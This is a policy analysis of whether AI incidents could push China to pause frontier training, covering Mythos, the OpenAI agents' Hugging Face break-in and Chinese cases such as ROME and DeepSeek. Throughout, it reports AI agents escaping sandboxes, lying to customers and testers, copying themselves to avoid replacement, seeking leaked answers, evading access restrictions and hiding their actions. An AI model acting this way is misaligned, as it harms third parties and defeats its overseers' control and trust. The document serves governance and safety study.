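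The response could go further in two ways. If agents built on several developers' models failed in the same way, especially by continuing after being told to stop, it would be hard to blame one company, and the Standing Committee would have to consider whether the models themselves were unsafe. Or Xi might issue a stern but vague instruction, and the agencies might overshoot as they did in 2021. For example, the planning commission could hold up approvals for new data centres, which would slow training even though nobody had ordered a pause. The second route seems more plausible than a formal pause, but the leaders could reverse it quickly once they saw the harm.

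### If job losses brought protests

In another scenario, call centres, accounting firms and software companies replace several million workers with AI within a year, and groups of dismissed employees gather outside offices in a dozen cities. This would bear more directly on the leaders' fears than a technical fault would. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers worry that AI could set off instability or a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin's six dangers include a threat to the political regime.

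Chinese regulators have changed AI rules on workers' behalf. According to Sheehan, public outcry led officials to add worker protections to the 2021 algorithm rules after journalists and academics documented how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules. The 2024 robotaxi freeze also followed complaints about jobs. In both cases, a recognisable group of workers could blame a specific product.

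General unemployment has had the opposite effect. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. In July it issued the softened AI rules. Beijing usually responds to unemployment by pursuing faster growth, and it expects AI to be one of the main sources of that growth. If AI caused unrest by eliminating jobs, officials would therefore still be relying on it to help address the problem.

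Based on the record, piecemeal freezes on deployment are most likely. City governments might stop issuing permits for a particular service, such as driverless delivery, and the labour ministry might press state companies not to replace staff. If protests spread between cities, the Standing Committee would probably take over, but it would first use the police, censorship and financial help for the unemployed. It might also slow the spread of AI across the economy, which would mean retreating from the "AI Plus" programme. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* says the programme requires 70% adoption in key industries by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Quietly lowering those targets would be a better sign of restraint than any speech about workers.

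A training pause would do little for the protesters, because the models already in use would have taken the jobs and companies could keep using them. Even people who expect serious disruption don't seem to want a pause. Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often meets officials from the planning commission, warns in his 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy* that work could become a privilege and that social conflict could intensify. But he also urges the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

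### Would the shock reach frontier policy?

None of these analysts gives a probability for either incident. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke comes closest on the technical side. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, written in October 2026, she thinks worrying behaviour by Chinese AI tools is probably "only a matter of time" because Chinese companies and consumers have taken up agents so eagerly. But the tools could behave worryingly without doing anything as serious as leaving a city without payments.

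Zhang predicted in 2024 that regulators were "highly unlikely" to act very aggressively against any large AI company. Regulators remembered the damage from the last campaign, and the poor reception of a draft rule on video games had just reminded them how nervous investors were. Her prediction was about ordinary regulation, so a disaster could overturn it. Carnegie's researchers write that the balance between development and security could shift if concerns about domestic stability became more prominent.

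Neither incident might get that far, however. Censors might remove the videos, local officials might restore the service or compensate the workers, and the leaders might hear that the problem was solved. Zhang's work supports part of this. She warns that the full harm from AI may become clear to top policymakers too late for them to reverse it, according to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*. Officials also readily hide bad news from the public, as the missing unemployment figures show.

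Censorship is weakest when many people experience the same thing at once. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, points to gaps in censorship at the start of the November 2022 protests. Censors could delete posts about a payments failure, but millions of people would still notice that they couldn't pay by phone in shops. Deleting posts would also not keep the news from the leaders, who have their own reporting channels. If local officials hid the early warnings, Zhang's model suggests that the eventual reaction would be harsher.

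The reply is convincing for the payments failure, which Beijing would almost certainly hear about within hours. It is weaker for job losses, because layoffs happen one company at a time and officials can blame them on a slow economy. In both cases, quick fixes are a more serious obstacle to restraint than censorship is. If disconnecting an agent restores the payments, or a local freeze ends the protests, the leaders can know everything that happened and still see no reason to restrict training.

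## How Beijing responded to American AI scares in 2026

Two alarming events at American laboratories in 2026 are a natural test of whether a scare abroad can change Beijing's AI policy. Neither seems to have harmed anyone in China, but Chinese officials, journalists and security experts followed both closely.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. The company said Mythos had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). The model had also escaped from a sealed-off test environment and reached the internet. In a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared a limited version with Apple, Google, Microsoft and a few other organisations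 so that they could repair their software, but no Chinese company took part.

In July OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on a hacking test that included tasks they could not solve. Some escaped their sandboxes, left each other notes and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. None alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed interest in altering their own records to hide what they had done, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Forlini (2026) reported that Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai, because the guardrails on American models had hindered its defence.

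The July break-in was a clear loss of control. Mythos had also escaped its sandbox, but people in China mostly feared it as a powerful weapon under American control.

### What Chinese media and experts said

Few Chinese commentators doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The reactions translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* include an opinion piece on the technology site GeekPark defending the decision to withhold the model. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that Mythos mattered mainly because it would let unskilled people carry out serious attacks, and that giving large companies a head start on their defences made sense.

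Others worried about being shut out. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could learn about a flaw and fix it early, while Chinese companies would have to find it themselves and would stay exposed longer. Founder Park, a sister site of GeekPark, said American laboratories might stop selling their best models openly, which would leave trailing developers unable to copy them or study how they work.

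The Hugging Face break-in drew a more varied response. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, covered it on 29 August in neutral, technical language. Its reporters asked how companies could detect such behaviour in time and stop groups of agents from making it worse, but suggested no new policy. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state newspaper gave prominence to a story with so little connection to China.

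State-run accounts on the social network Weibo took a more patriotic line, promoting hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one for help. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had "saved the day", which was probably an exaggeration. A Hugging Face manager said the company had used it to contain the attack very quickly, but the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both main investigations and saw no evidence that open models had provided much defence while the attack was under way. ChinaTalk concludes that engineers mostly used the model afterwards, to work out what had happened. It also cautions that Chinese outlets often choose a nationalist angle without an order from Beijing, because it attracts readers.

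Specialists took the agents' behaviour more seriously. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, advised companies to treat every agent as a potential insider threat, restrict its privileges and set up automatic cut-offs. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, wrote that a human hacker gives up after a few hundred failures, whereas an agent can fail ten thousand times and try again. He wanted firm limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access. He also said the main lesson for China was not simply that its models beat American ones. Both men proposed safer ways to run agents, but neither suggested slowing the development of better ones.

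### What companies and ministries did

No Chinese laboratory or ministry has announced a pause or cap on training in response to either event. Mythos alarmed the government, which responded by pressing domestic companies to match the technology, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

On 24 June Zhou's company, 360, unveiled two security tools, one of which he called "China's version of Mythos". According to *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws with that tool, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify those figures. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind in basic capability, and 360 tried to make up the difference by combining them with automated tools and its own security expertise.

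In August Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, but it delayed publishing the model's weights and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, could not recall a Chinese laboratory publicly doing this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai's delay is the closest thing to restraint in the episode, and Anthropic's example may have influenced it. But Z.ai appears to have made the decision itself, and it had already trained the model. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring would offer little protection once other people could run the weights on their own machines, so a delay only helps if defenders use the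 time to repair their software.

The commerce ministry considered a broader restriction. In June and early July it met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released, according to Business Standard's *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*, another Reuters report. Two of its unnamed sources said officials were particularly worried that Washington might use Mythos to find software weaknesses and exploit them against China. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026).

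Such a rule would be a release restriction, and it would reduce the reach that China's open models have won. Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, saw a safety problem behind the discussions and said China would have to face the fact that some models will become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. However, the ministry's other ideas suggest that it was mainly guarding national assets. Officials discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in Chinese start-ups. All of this was still under discussion in July, and Xi spoke in favour of open source in the middle of that month.

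### Concern, dismissal or a reason to catch up

One reading of this record is that the scares raised concern in Beijing and reopened talks with Washington. In May, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, describes AI safety as returning to the public diplomatic agenda for the first time since 2024. The official talks that followed support this reading, and so does TC260's September framework, which describes models breaking out of a test and into real systems.

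The evidence is stronger for a change in Washington, though. The claim that Beijing was alarmed came from American officials, while China's foreign ministry said on 7 May that it had no information about any talks. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration had shown little interest in an AI dialogue until Mythos changed the situation. Xi's July statement about keeping AI under human control could reflect concern about Mythos, but it can't have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. He spoke on 17 July, and OpenAI didn't announce its models' role until 21 July, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026).

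A second reading is that Beijing dismissed the scares as American fearmongering, or as a problem for Americans to fix. The foreign ministry used the word "fearmongering" in September, but it was answering calls to slow down after an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic, describing an "American disease" in which technology leaders are so sure of their values that they mistake their safety standards for the world's. ChinaTalk regards the channel as an authoritative outlet for Beijing's views. Some Chinese participants in the exchanges that Geopolitechs describes also say that if Americans are truly worried, they should regulate their own companies before asking anything of China.

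These critics mostly rejected the American remedy or questioned the motive behind it. Hall, Pan and Baptista reported for Reuters, in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, that Chinese researchers and state media argued that slowing frontier development could preserve the American lead. A person can believe this and still think the models are dangerous. The Yuyuan Tantian author wanted a scientific definition of a safety threat that both countries could accept, which leaves room for negotiation.

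The third reading, that the scares strengthened the case for catching up, fits the government's actions best. Zhou made the most dramatic version of this argument when he launched 360's tools. He called Mythos the equivalent of a nuclear weapon in cyberspace and said that nuclear war had never happened because both sides had the bomb, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. He said that if the United States could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses but China could not do the same, the result would be "one-sided transparency". By this reasoning, every frightening report about an American model is a reason to build a Chinese one. Zhou also had a commercial interest in the comparison because he sells cybersecurity products.

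On 17 September, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters that American developers, with their enormous computing power, may be able to see risks that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese companies therefore "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He added that China had to balance AI development against managing its risks. Huawei makes the computing equipment that faster AI development would require, but Xu also said that the company could not meet existing demand, so he had little need to seek more business.

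If Xu is right, Chinese developers will start to worry once their models are powerful enough. But by then American laboratories will probably have advanced further and be reporting new dangers, and the same argument would justify another round of catching up. Thorbecke calls acceleration the wrong answer for both countries. She points out that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and that competition on this scale makes even Silicon Valley's pace look slow.

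The scares' effect on the pace of Chinese AI development is harder to judge. Chinese companies were already trying to close the gap with American ones. In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai forecast a Chinese model in Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027. Mythos may have shifted effort towards finding software flaws more than it raised the overall pace.

### How the scares fare on the four questions

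Beijing clearly learned about Mythos, since it was a prominent concern in meetings held by a central ministry. The leaders very probably heard about Hugging Face too, because Xinhua and the science ministry's newspaper covered it. However, no member of the Standing Committee is known to have mentioned either event by name.

The answer to the second question explains more of the outcome. With Mythos, officials saw the danger as the United States having a tool that China lacked, so the obvious response was to build their own. The Hugging Face incident should have been different, because the agents acted on their own and their targets were American. Huang and Zhou did attribute the problem to the technology. But many state outlets blamed OpenAI, and the use of a Chinese model in the clean-up made it easy for them to turn the incident into a story about Chinese strength.

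The government could take some measures that required little sacrifice, such as tighter rules for agents, and it was already working on some of them. A training pause would have left China further behind in the capability that frightened it. The fourth question barely applies, since the leadership had imposed no restraint that could outlast the shock.

### Why a similar scare at home might work

In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing understands that AI-driven cyber threats will eventually reach China but does not yet feel much urgency. ChinaTalk cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who argues that China will not take meaningful action until it sees AI safety as a domestic priority. He compares the situation to Chinese climate policy a decade ago.

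China's leaders can do more about an AI failure at home than about one abroad. If OpenAI's agents misbehave, Chinese regulators cannot inspect the logs or order the company to stop. If a Chinese company's agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, the Cyberspace Administration could demand an explanation that day, and the public would expect it to. Officials would find it difficult to blame Washington, and a more powerful Chinese model would not be an obvious remedy. They could still blame the company alone, as they have in the past, so a domestic scare would not guarantee restraint either.

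Distance also makes the risk seem theoretical. Sullivan says Chinese officials have regarded American talk of losing control of AI as abstract and not very relevant to how China uses it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that the officials are as unaware of the dangers as they claim. He told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Technologists who despair at being so far behind are more likely to ask for more chips than for a pause.

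Analysts often use historical comparisons to discuss how large a foreign event would have to be to lead China to restrain frontier AI. Geopolitechs lists the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped lead to the nuclear test ban and non-proliferation treaties, and the Chernobyl disaster, which produced international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. In May it suggested that Mythos might play a similar role. An AI agreement modelled on the Chernobyl rules would require governments to warn each other but would not slow development. The test ban did limit testing, but China rejected the 1963 treaty and exploded its first atomic bomb the following year. It was behind the leading powers and saw the treaty as a way for them to keep their advantage.

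A foreign event would therefore probably have to do serious damage inside China. American experts in the exchanges that Geopolitechs describes argue that this could easily happen, because a catastrophe's effects would spread quickly across borders. If an American company's AI agents escaped and shut down hospitals in several countries, including China, Beijing would probably first accuse the United States and strengthen its own defences. It would have a reason to restrain its own developers only if Chinese models could plainly do the same.

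## Misbehaving Chinese agents and the prospect of a scare at home

Chinese models have already behaved in some of the ways that alarmed people about American models, though they have done much less damage. The evidence includes experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, accidents during training, and a group of agents that caused a nuisance on the public internet in autumn 2026.

Reuters' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* (29 September 2026) is the broadest survey. Reuters examined more than 200 documents, from university papers to technical reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed behaviour such as deceiving people, copying themselves or pushing at their limits. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped to the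 wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown.

The review could have missed an escape that a company kept quiet. Scott Singer of Carnegie told the reporters that outsiders don't know whether China has had an incident like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because companies might not report one publicly. Some of the agents in the review also had foreign developers or operators, so it is better evidence about Chinese models than about how carefully Chinese companies run them.

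### Lying and self-copying in staged tests

In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from three universities and the AI security laboratory of 360, Zhou Hongyi's company, had agents compete for contracts from simulated customers. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. Models from Alibaba and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and a DeepSeek model did so in 84%. When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Officials have a practical reason to care, because the government's May 2026 policy on agents lists bidding and tendering as possible uses.

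Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how 11 agents handled broken tools and missing files. Agents guessed answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers told Reuters that this differed from the familiar problem of models inventing facts, because the agents had information showing the task had failed.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that a system running on an Alibaba model had copied itself to another computing environment without being told to, after coming across information that it was about to be replaced. In other tests, it devised strategies to survive being shut down.

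These experiments show what the models can do under pressure, but an official could reasonably discount them because the researchers built the situations to expose failures. American models gave similar results in the bidding test. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told Reuters that "the ingredients necessary for an uncontrolled escape are present". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought the Chinese examples were not particularly dangerous at current levels of capability, but he expected misbehaviour to become harder to deal with as agents improved.

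Moonshot's Kimi K3 went further in a security test. Researchers said that in August it bypassed a sandbox of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune. Thorbecke attributes a similar finding to the US-based Frontier Security, which said the model had exploited a loophole during cybersecurity testing. Both accounts probably describe the same event. A model in such a test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so finding one in the sandbox is less surprising than it would be during ordinary work.

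### Accidents in training at Alibaba and DeepSeek

ROME is an Alibaba-linked model that its developers trained to write software and carry out other long tasks. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an accident during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs. The developers then compared the firewall's alerts with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code.

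The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. The alerts also recorded attempts to probe internal networks. Nobody had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

Reuters reports that security systems detected and stopped the activity, and that nothing suggests the agent established itself on the outside machine. In the developers' less reassuring account, the firewall flagged the activity, but the behaviour came back at irregular intervals while the team was still investigating the wrong cause. That is close to a loss of control, because the operators could not promptly correct behaviour they had not authorised. However, the evidence comes only from the developers, who don't say how much computing power the agent diverted.

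To fix the failures, they sorted them into categories, built tasks with hidden security traps, and trained the model further on examples of safe behaviour. They also called on other researchers to study the problem.

DeepSeek disclosed a wider range of misbehaviour in September 2026. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in which the company trains and evaluates its agents. Some agents searched for leaked answers instead of solving their tasks, and some tried to forge requests from users. After engineers restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted the file system, forcing it to shut down.

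Other damage came from mistakes. In one security exercise, an agent crashed its own machine by running an attack there instead of on the intended target. The paper reports no harm to outside systems, so it describes a company struggling to control agents on its own systems more than it describes an escape.

DeepSeek runs so many agents that even rare misbehaviour matters. A single unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. If agents misbehaved in one of every 100,000, staff would have 30 cases a day to find. DeepSeek also uses agents to build the environments in which it trains other agents, so people have less direct knowledge of what happens in them. Huang and colleagues write that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and that their access controls address only part of the problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote the paper, so the warning has support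 at the top of the company.

### Tencent's agents on the public internet

On 14 October an informal group of researchers called Swarmchasers published a report on agents running on Tencent's cloud. The group counted 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October to retrieve information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. That is about 256 a day. The questions were trivial, such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo people use most.

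When Amap blocked routine requests, the agents tried other ways to get the data, in a few cases using another company's credentials. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had entered private systems.

The link to Tencent was thin at first, resting on internet addresses, the name of a proxy server and anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. Tencent confirmed the link on 16 October. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026), its AI unit, Hunyuan, said some agents had "exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other developers' models. The unit said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination and was tightening network controls and monitoring.

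Tencent said the models were not its own Hunyuan models, but the reports do not identify them. Several agents told the researchers they were Anthropic's Claude. The researchers thought this unlikely and suggested that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those used in Anthropic's coding software. The case shows that a Chinese company can fail to control its agents, but not that a Chinese model caused the misbehavior.

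It also suggests that Tencent was not watching closely. The agents were still active after Swarmchasers published a preliminary report, and they seemed to have read it, since they began using the researchers' term "fleet". That detail comes from Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article.

Thorbecke points out in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that Beijing released proposed export controls on advanced AI the same day Tencent responded. The controls would cover agents that can plan and coordinate on their own, and officials cited the risk of AI escaping human control. Tencent's agents probably didn't prompt the proposal, because the commerce ministry had been discussing such controls since the summer. The proposal still matters because officials used loss of control to justify a restriction.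 But it would limit only exports, so Chinese laboratories could go on training.

### Who found each problem and what followed

| Case | Setting | Who noticed | Who disclosed it | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan self-copying | Staged test | University researchers | The researchers | None known |
| Kimi K3 | Security test | Outside testers | Outside testers | None known |
| ROME | Accident in training | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | The developers | New safety training |
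| DeepSeek | Misbehaviour in training | The company | The company | Tighter access controls |
| Tencent | Public internet | Swarmchasers | Swarmchasers, then Tencent | Tighter network controls and monitoring |

No regulator is known to have punished any of these companies or ordered them to change their training. The clearest official reaction came from Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the cybersecurity coordination bureau at the Cyberspace Administration. On 1 September she said that incidents disclosed by major technology companies, in which models escaped test environments, showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say which companies or whether they were Chinese, but she mentioned attacks on real production systems outside the test, which fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything then known in China.

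ROME is the most useful warning among these cases. Its behaviour arose without a prompt, extended beyond the intended sandbox, used real resources and kept recurring before its developers understood it. Tencent's agents behaved less dangerously, but their case may have more political effect because outsiders exposed it and the company had to answer in public. A long technical paper disclosed ROME's behaviour in December 2025, but the wider press didn't report it until March.

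Chinese developers have disclosed more than one might expect, at least in academic work. Two published embarrassing details that no outsider had found. However, researchers gain credit for describing a technical problem they have solved, and would gain much less from describing one that had damaged a bank or a government network. Reuters notes that Chinese companies have not faced the public scrutiny, or the warnings from their own employees and executives, that American companies have.

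### What companies must report, and what the public might hear

The main duty to report an AI accident seems to come from China's cybersecurity rules. National measures on incident reporting, in force since November 2025, cover incidents above a set level of severity. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell their supervising department and the police within one hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace administration. When an infrastructure incident falls into the two most serious classes, the supervising department must alert the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour.

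These rules define an incident by the harm to networks, data or services, and they count software defects among the causes. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers would clearly qualify, but a model that lied to its testers or wasted some of its developer's computing power probably would not. Companies could therefore withhold many of the most informative warnings without breaking the rules. The Tencent case is further complicated because researchers traced the traffic to servers in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system.

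The 2023 generative AI measures add a duty to report illegal content, which does little for this kind of problem. The May 2026 policy on agents is more relevant because it says agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and recalls. But as The Tribune points out, China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Regulators would depend heavily on what a company chose to tell them about events inside its laboratory.

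If AI caused serious harm, China's general emergency system would take over. It sorts emergencies into four grades, and the central government handles the most serious. The national emergency plan, which the Party and government revised in February 2025, lists AI among the risks officials should prepare for. It sets out a chain of command but doesn't specify when a model has become too dangerous to train.

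China's leaders could well learn of a serious incident that the public never hears about. In mid-2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. Censors removed discussion of the leak from Chinese social media. Days later the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better protection of personal information but did not publicly acknowledge the leak. An AI accident inside a laboratory would be easier to hide, because no stolen files would be on sale and no customers would have lost a service.

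Secrecy could make restraint easier, because the leaders could tell three or four laboratories to stop a training run without admitting that a national champion had lost control of its model. But the leaders would also feel less pressure to act, and the companies would have little reason to keep following an unpublished order after the alarm had passed. Washington might not learn of the pause, in which case it would have no reason to match it.

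### Liu Chong's proposal for graded responses

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, has proposed graded responses to AI dangers, including agreement on when training should be slowed or halted. A government that had agreed on this beforehand would not need to improvise a halt. Liu's proposal is notable because his think tank is linked to the Ministry of State Security, whose minister, Chen Yixin, left loss of control off his own list of dangers. But a scholar at an affiliated institute can float ideas that the ministry has not adopted, so the proposal can't be taken as policy.

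Grades are attractive because they connect a particular kind of evidence to a particular action. Tencent's zoo queries, for example, might warrant a report and better monitoring. After an accident like ROME's, the developer might have to stop only that run until inspectors understood the cause. A model that kept operating after its developer tried to shut it down might justify a halt at every laboratory training similar systems.

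Such a scale would help assign blame, because a company could not dismiss the behaviour as bad luck if it met a threshold the government had already set. It would also make a pause look as if the government was applying a rule rather than panicking. But the behaviour would be hard to measure, because most of the relevant evidence is in the developers' own logs, and a company would have a strong reason not to look for a finding it knew would halt its work.

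### The smallest incident that might stop training

The cases so far suggest that a smaller incident would not make a pause plausible. The ROME accident had no outside victim, and its developers could address it with more training. Tencent's agents caused trouble only for a map service, and tighter network controls were an obvious remedy. To make a pause plausible, an incident would have to harm something the state cares about, persist after the usual fixes and implicate more than one company.

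Suppose a large Chinese developer is training an agent on machines isolated from the internet. The agent gets out anyway and reaches a provincial government's cloud. The company ends the training run, but copies of the agent keep restarting elsewhere for three days, and hospitals across the province cannot register patients. The Cyberspace Administration then orders other leading laboratories to search their logs, and two find that their own agents have tried to do the same.

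This scenario doesn't require any deaths, and most of the country might never hear the full story. Each part of it rules out a milder response. If the machines had been online, officials could order companies to disconnect them. If the developer had stopped the agent within minutes, officials could praise its emergency procedures. If only one laboratory had the problem, they could punish it and let its competitors carry on.

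A pause would probably halt reinforcement learning for the most capable agents until inspectors had checked each laboratory, perhaps for a month or two. Companies could keep selling existing models and might continue other kinds of training. In July, officials from the Cyberspace Administration told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to Reuters. If the American companies kept training, a one-month halt would lengthen a lag of that size by a sixth to a third. China's leaders could probably accept that after a serious scare, but they would find a six-month halt much harder to accept.

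Even this incident might not lead to a wider pause. The Standing Committee could let training continue with state inspectors on site, or halt it only at the company where the incident began. Either response would fit the record of the past few years better than a wider pause, which still looks less likely than not.

No analyst appears to have published odds for a training pause after a domestic accident. Thorbecke expects more worrying incidents. Shea-Blymyer told Reuters it was prudent to take the test results as a warning, and four other experts who reviewed the cases made similar comments. None of these comments includes a prediction of how Beijing would react.

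If Chinese developers are three to six months behind and misbehaviour depends mainly on capability, then roughly between October 2026 and January 2027 they could be training agents comparable to those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It could take longer if OpenAI's test used models well ahead of its public ones, and similar ability wouldn't guarantee a similar accident. But Chinese laboratories may soon be running very large numbers of such agents, and regulators will learn of most failures only if the companies report them.

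## What Washington proposed from 2024 to 2026 and what Beijing accepted

Even without an accident, Washington could give Beijing a reason to slow down by offering to hold back too. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI several times since 2024, so there is a record of what each side proposed and what Beijing was willing to accept.

The talks go back to a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, where Xi and President Biden authorised talks for the following year. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. The main meetings since then are listed below.

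| Meeting | American side | Chinese side | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials | Officials from the foreign ministry and other agencies | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden | Xi | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump | Xi | A government dialogue, announced by China |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer | He Lifeng, Li Chenggang | First AI exchange within the trade talks |
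| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump | Xi | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump, with Bessent and Marco Rubio | Xi | Humans to take part in military decisions, according to Bessent |

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led a large American delegation to Geneva to discuss the danger of AI systems running out of control. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed the danger as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

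The official statements afterwards were more polite but showed the same disagreement. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". If he is right, they would distrust a proposal to limit frontier training. But he was describing a general attitude, and nothing on the public record suggests the Americans proposed such a limit in Geneva. The American election was less than six months away, so Chinese officials had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might soon leave office.

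Biden and Xi reached an agreement in November 2024, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima. Both governments' statements affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times describes this as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the agreed wording is narrower. Under it, an officer could still use AI to detect missiles or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

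The promise required very little of either side. The United States had adopted the same policy for itself in 2022, and China's leadership, attached as it is to central control, would hardly want a machine making that decision. The statement included no inspections and set no conditions on how either country develops AI. Sullivan still valued it as "a breaking of the seal", because the two governments had finally agreed on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until the Mythos scare.

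### The Beijing and Washington summits

Days before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI like those the two countries have in other sensitive areas. The official said its level of formality was still undecided. Trump was seeking agreements on AI, agriculture and aviation, according to AFP's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi, but details scarce* (2026), but few details had emerged when the summit ended on 15 May.

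The two governments then gave different accounts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing thus announced talks that Washington had asked for. The White House may have thought the arrangement too vague to list, or may not have wanted to advertise talks with a rival it had promised to beat.

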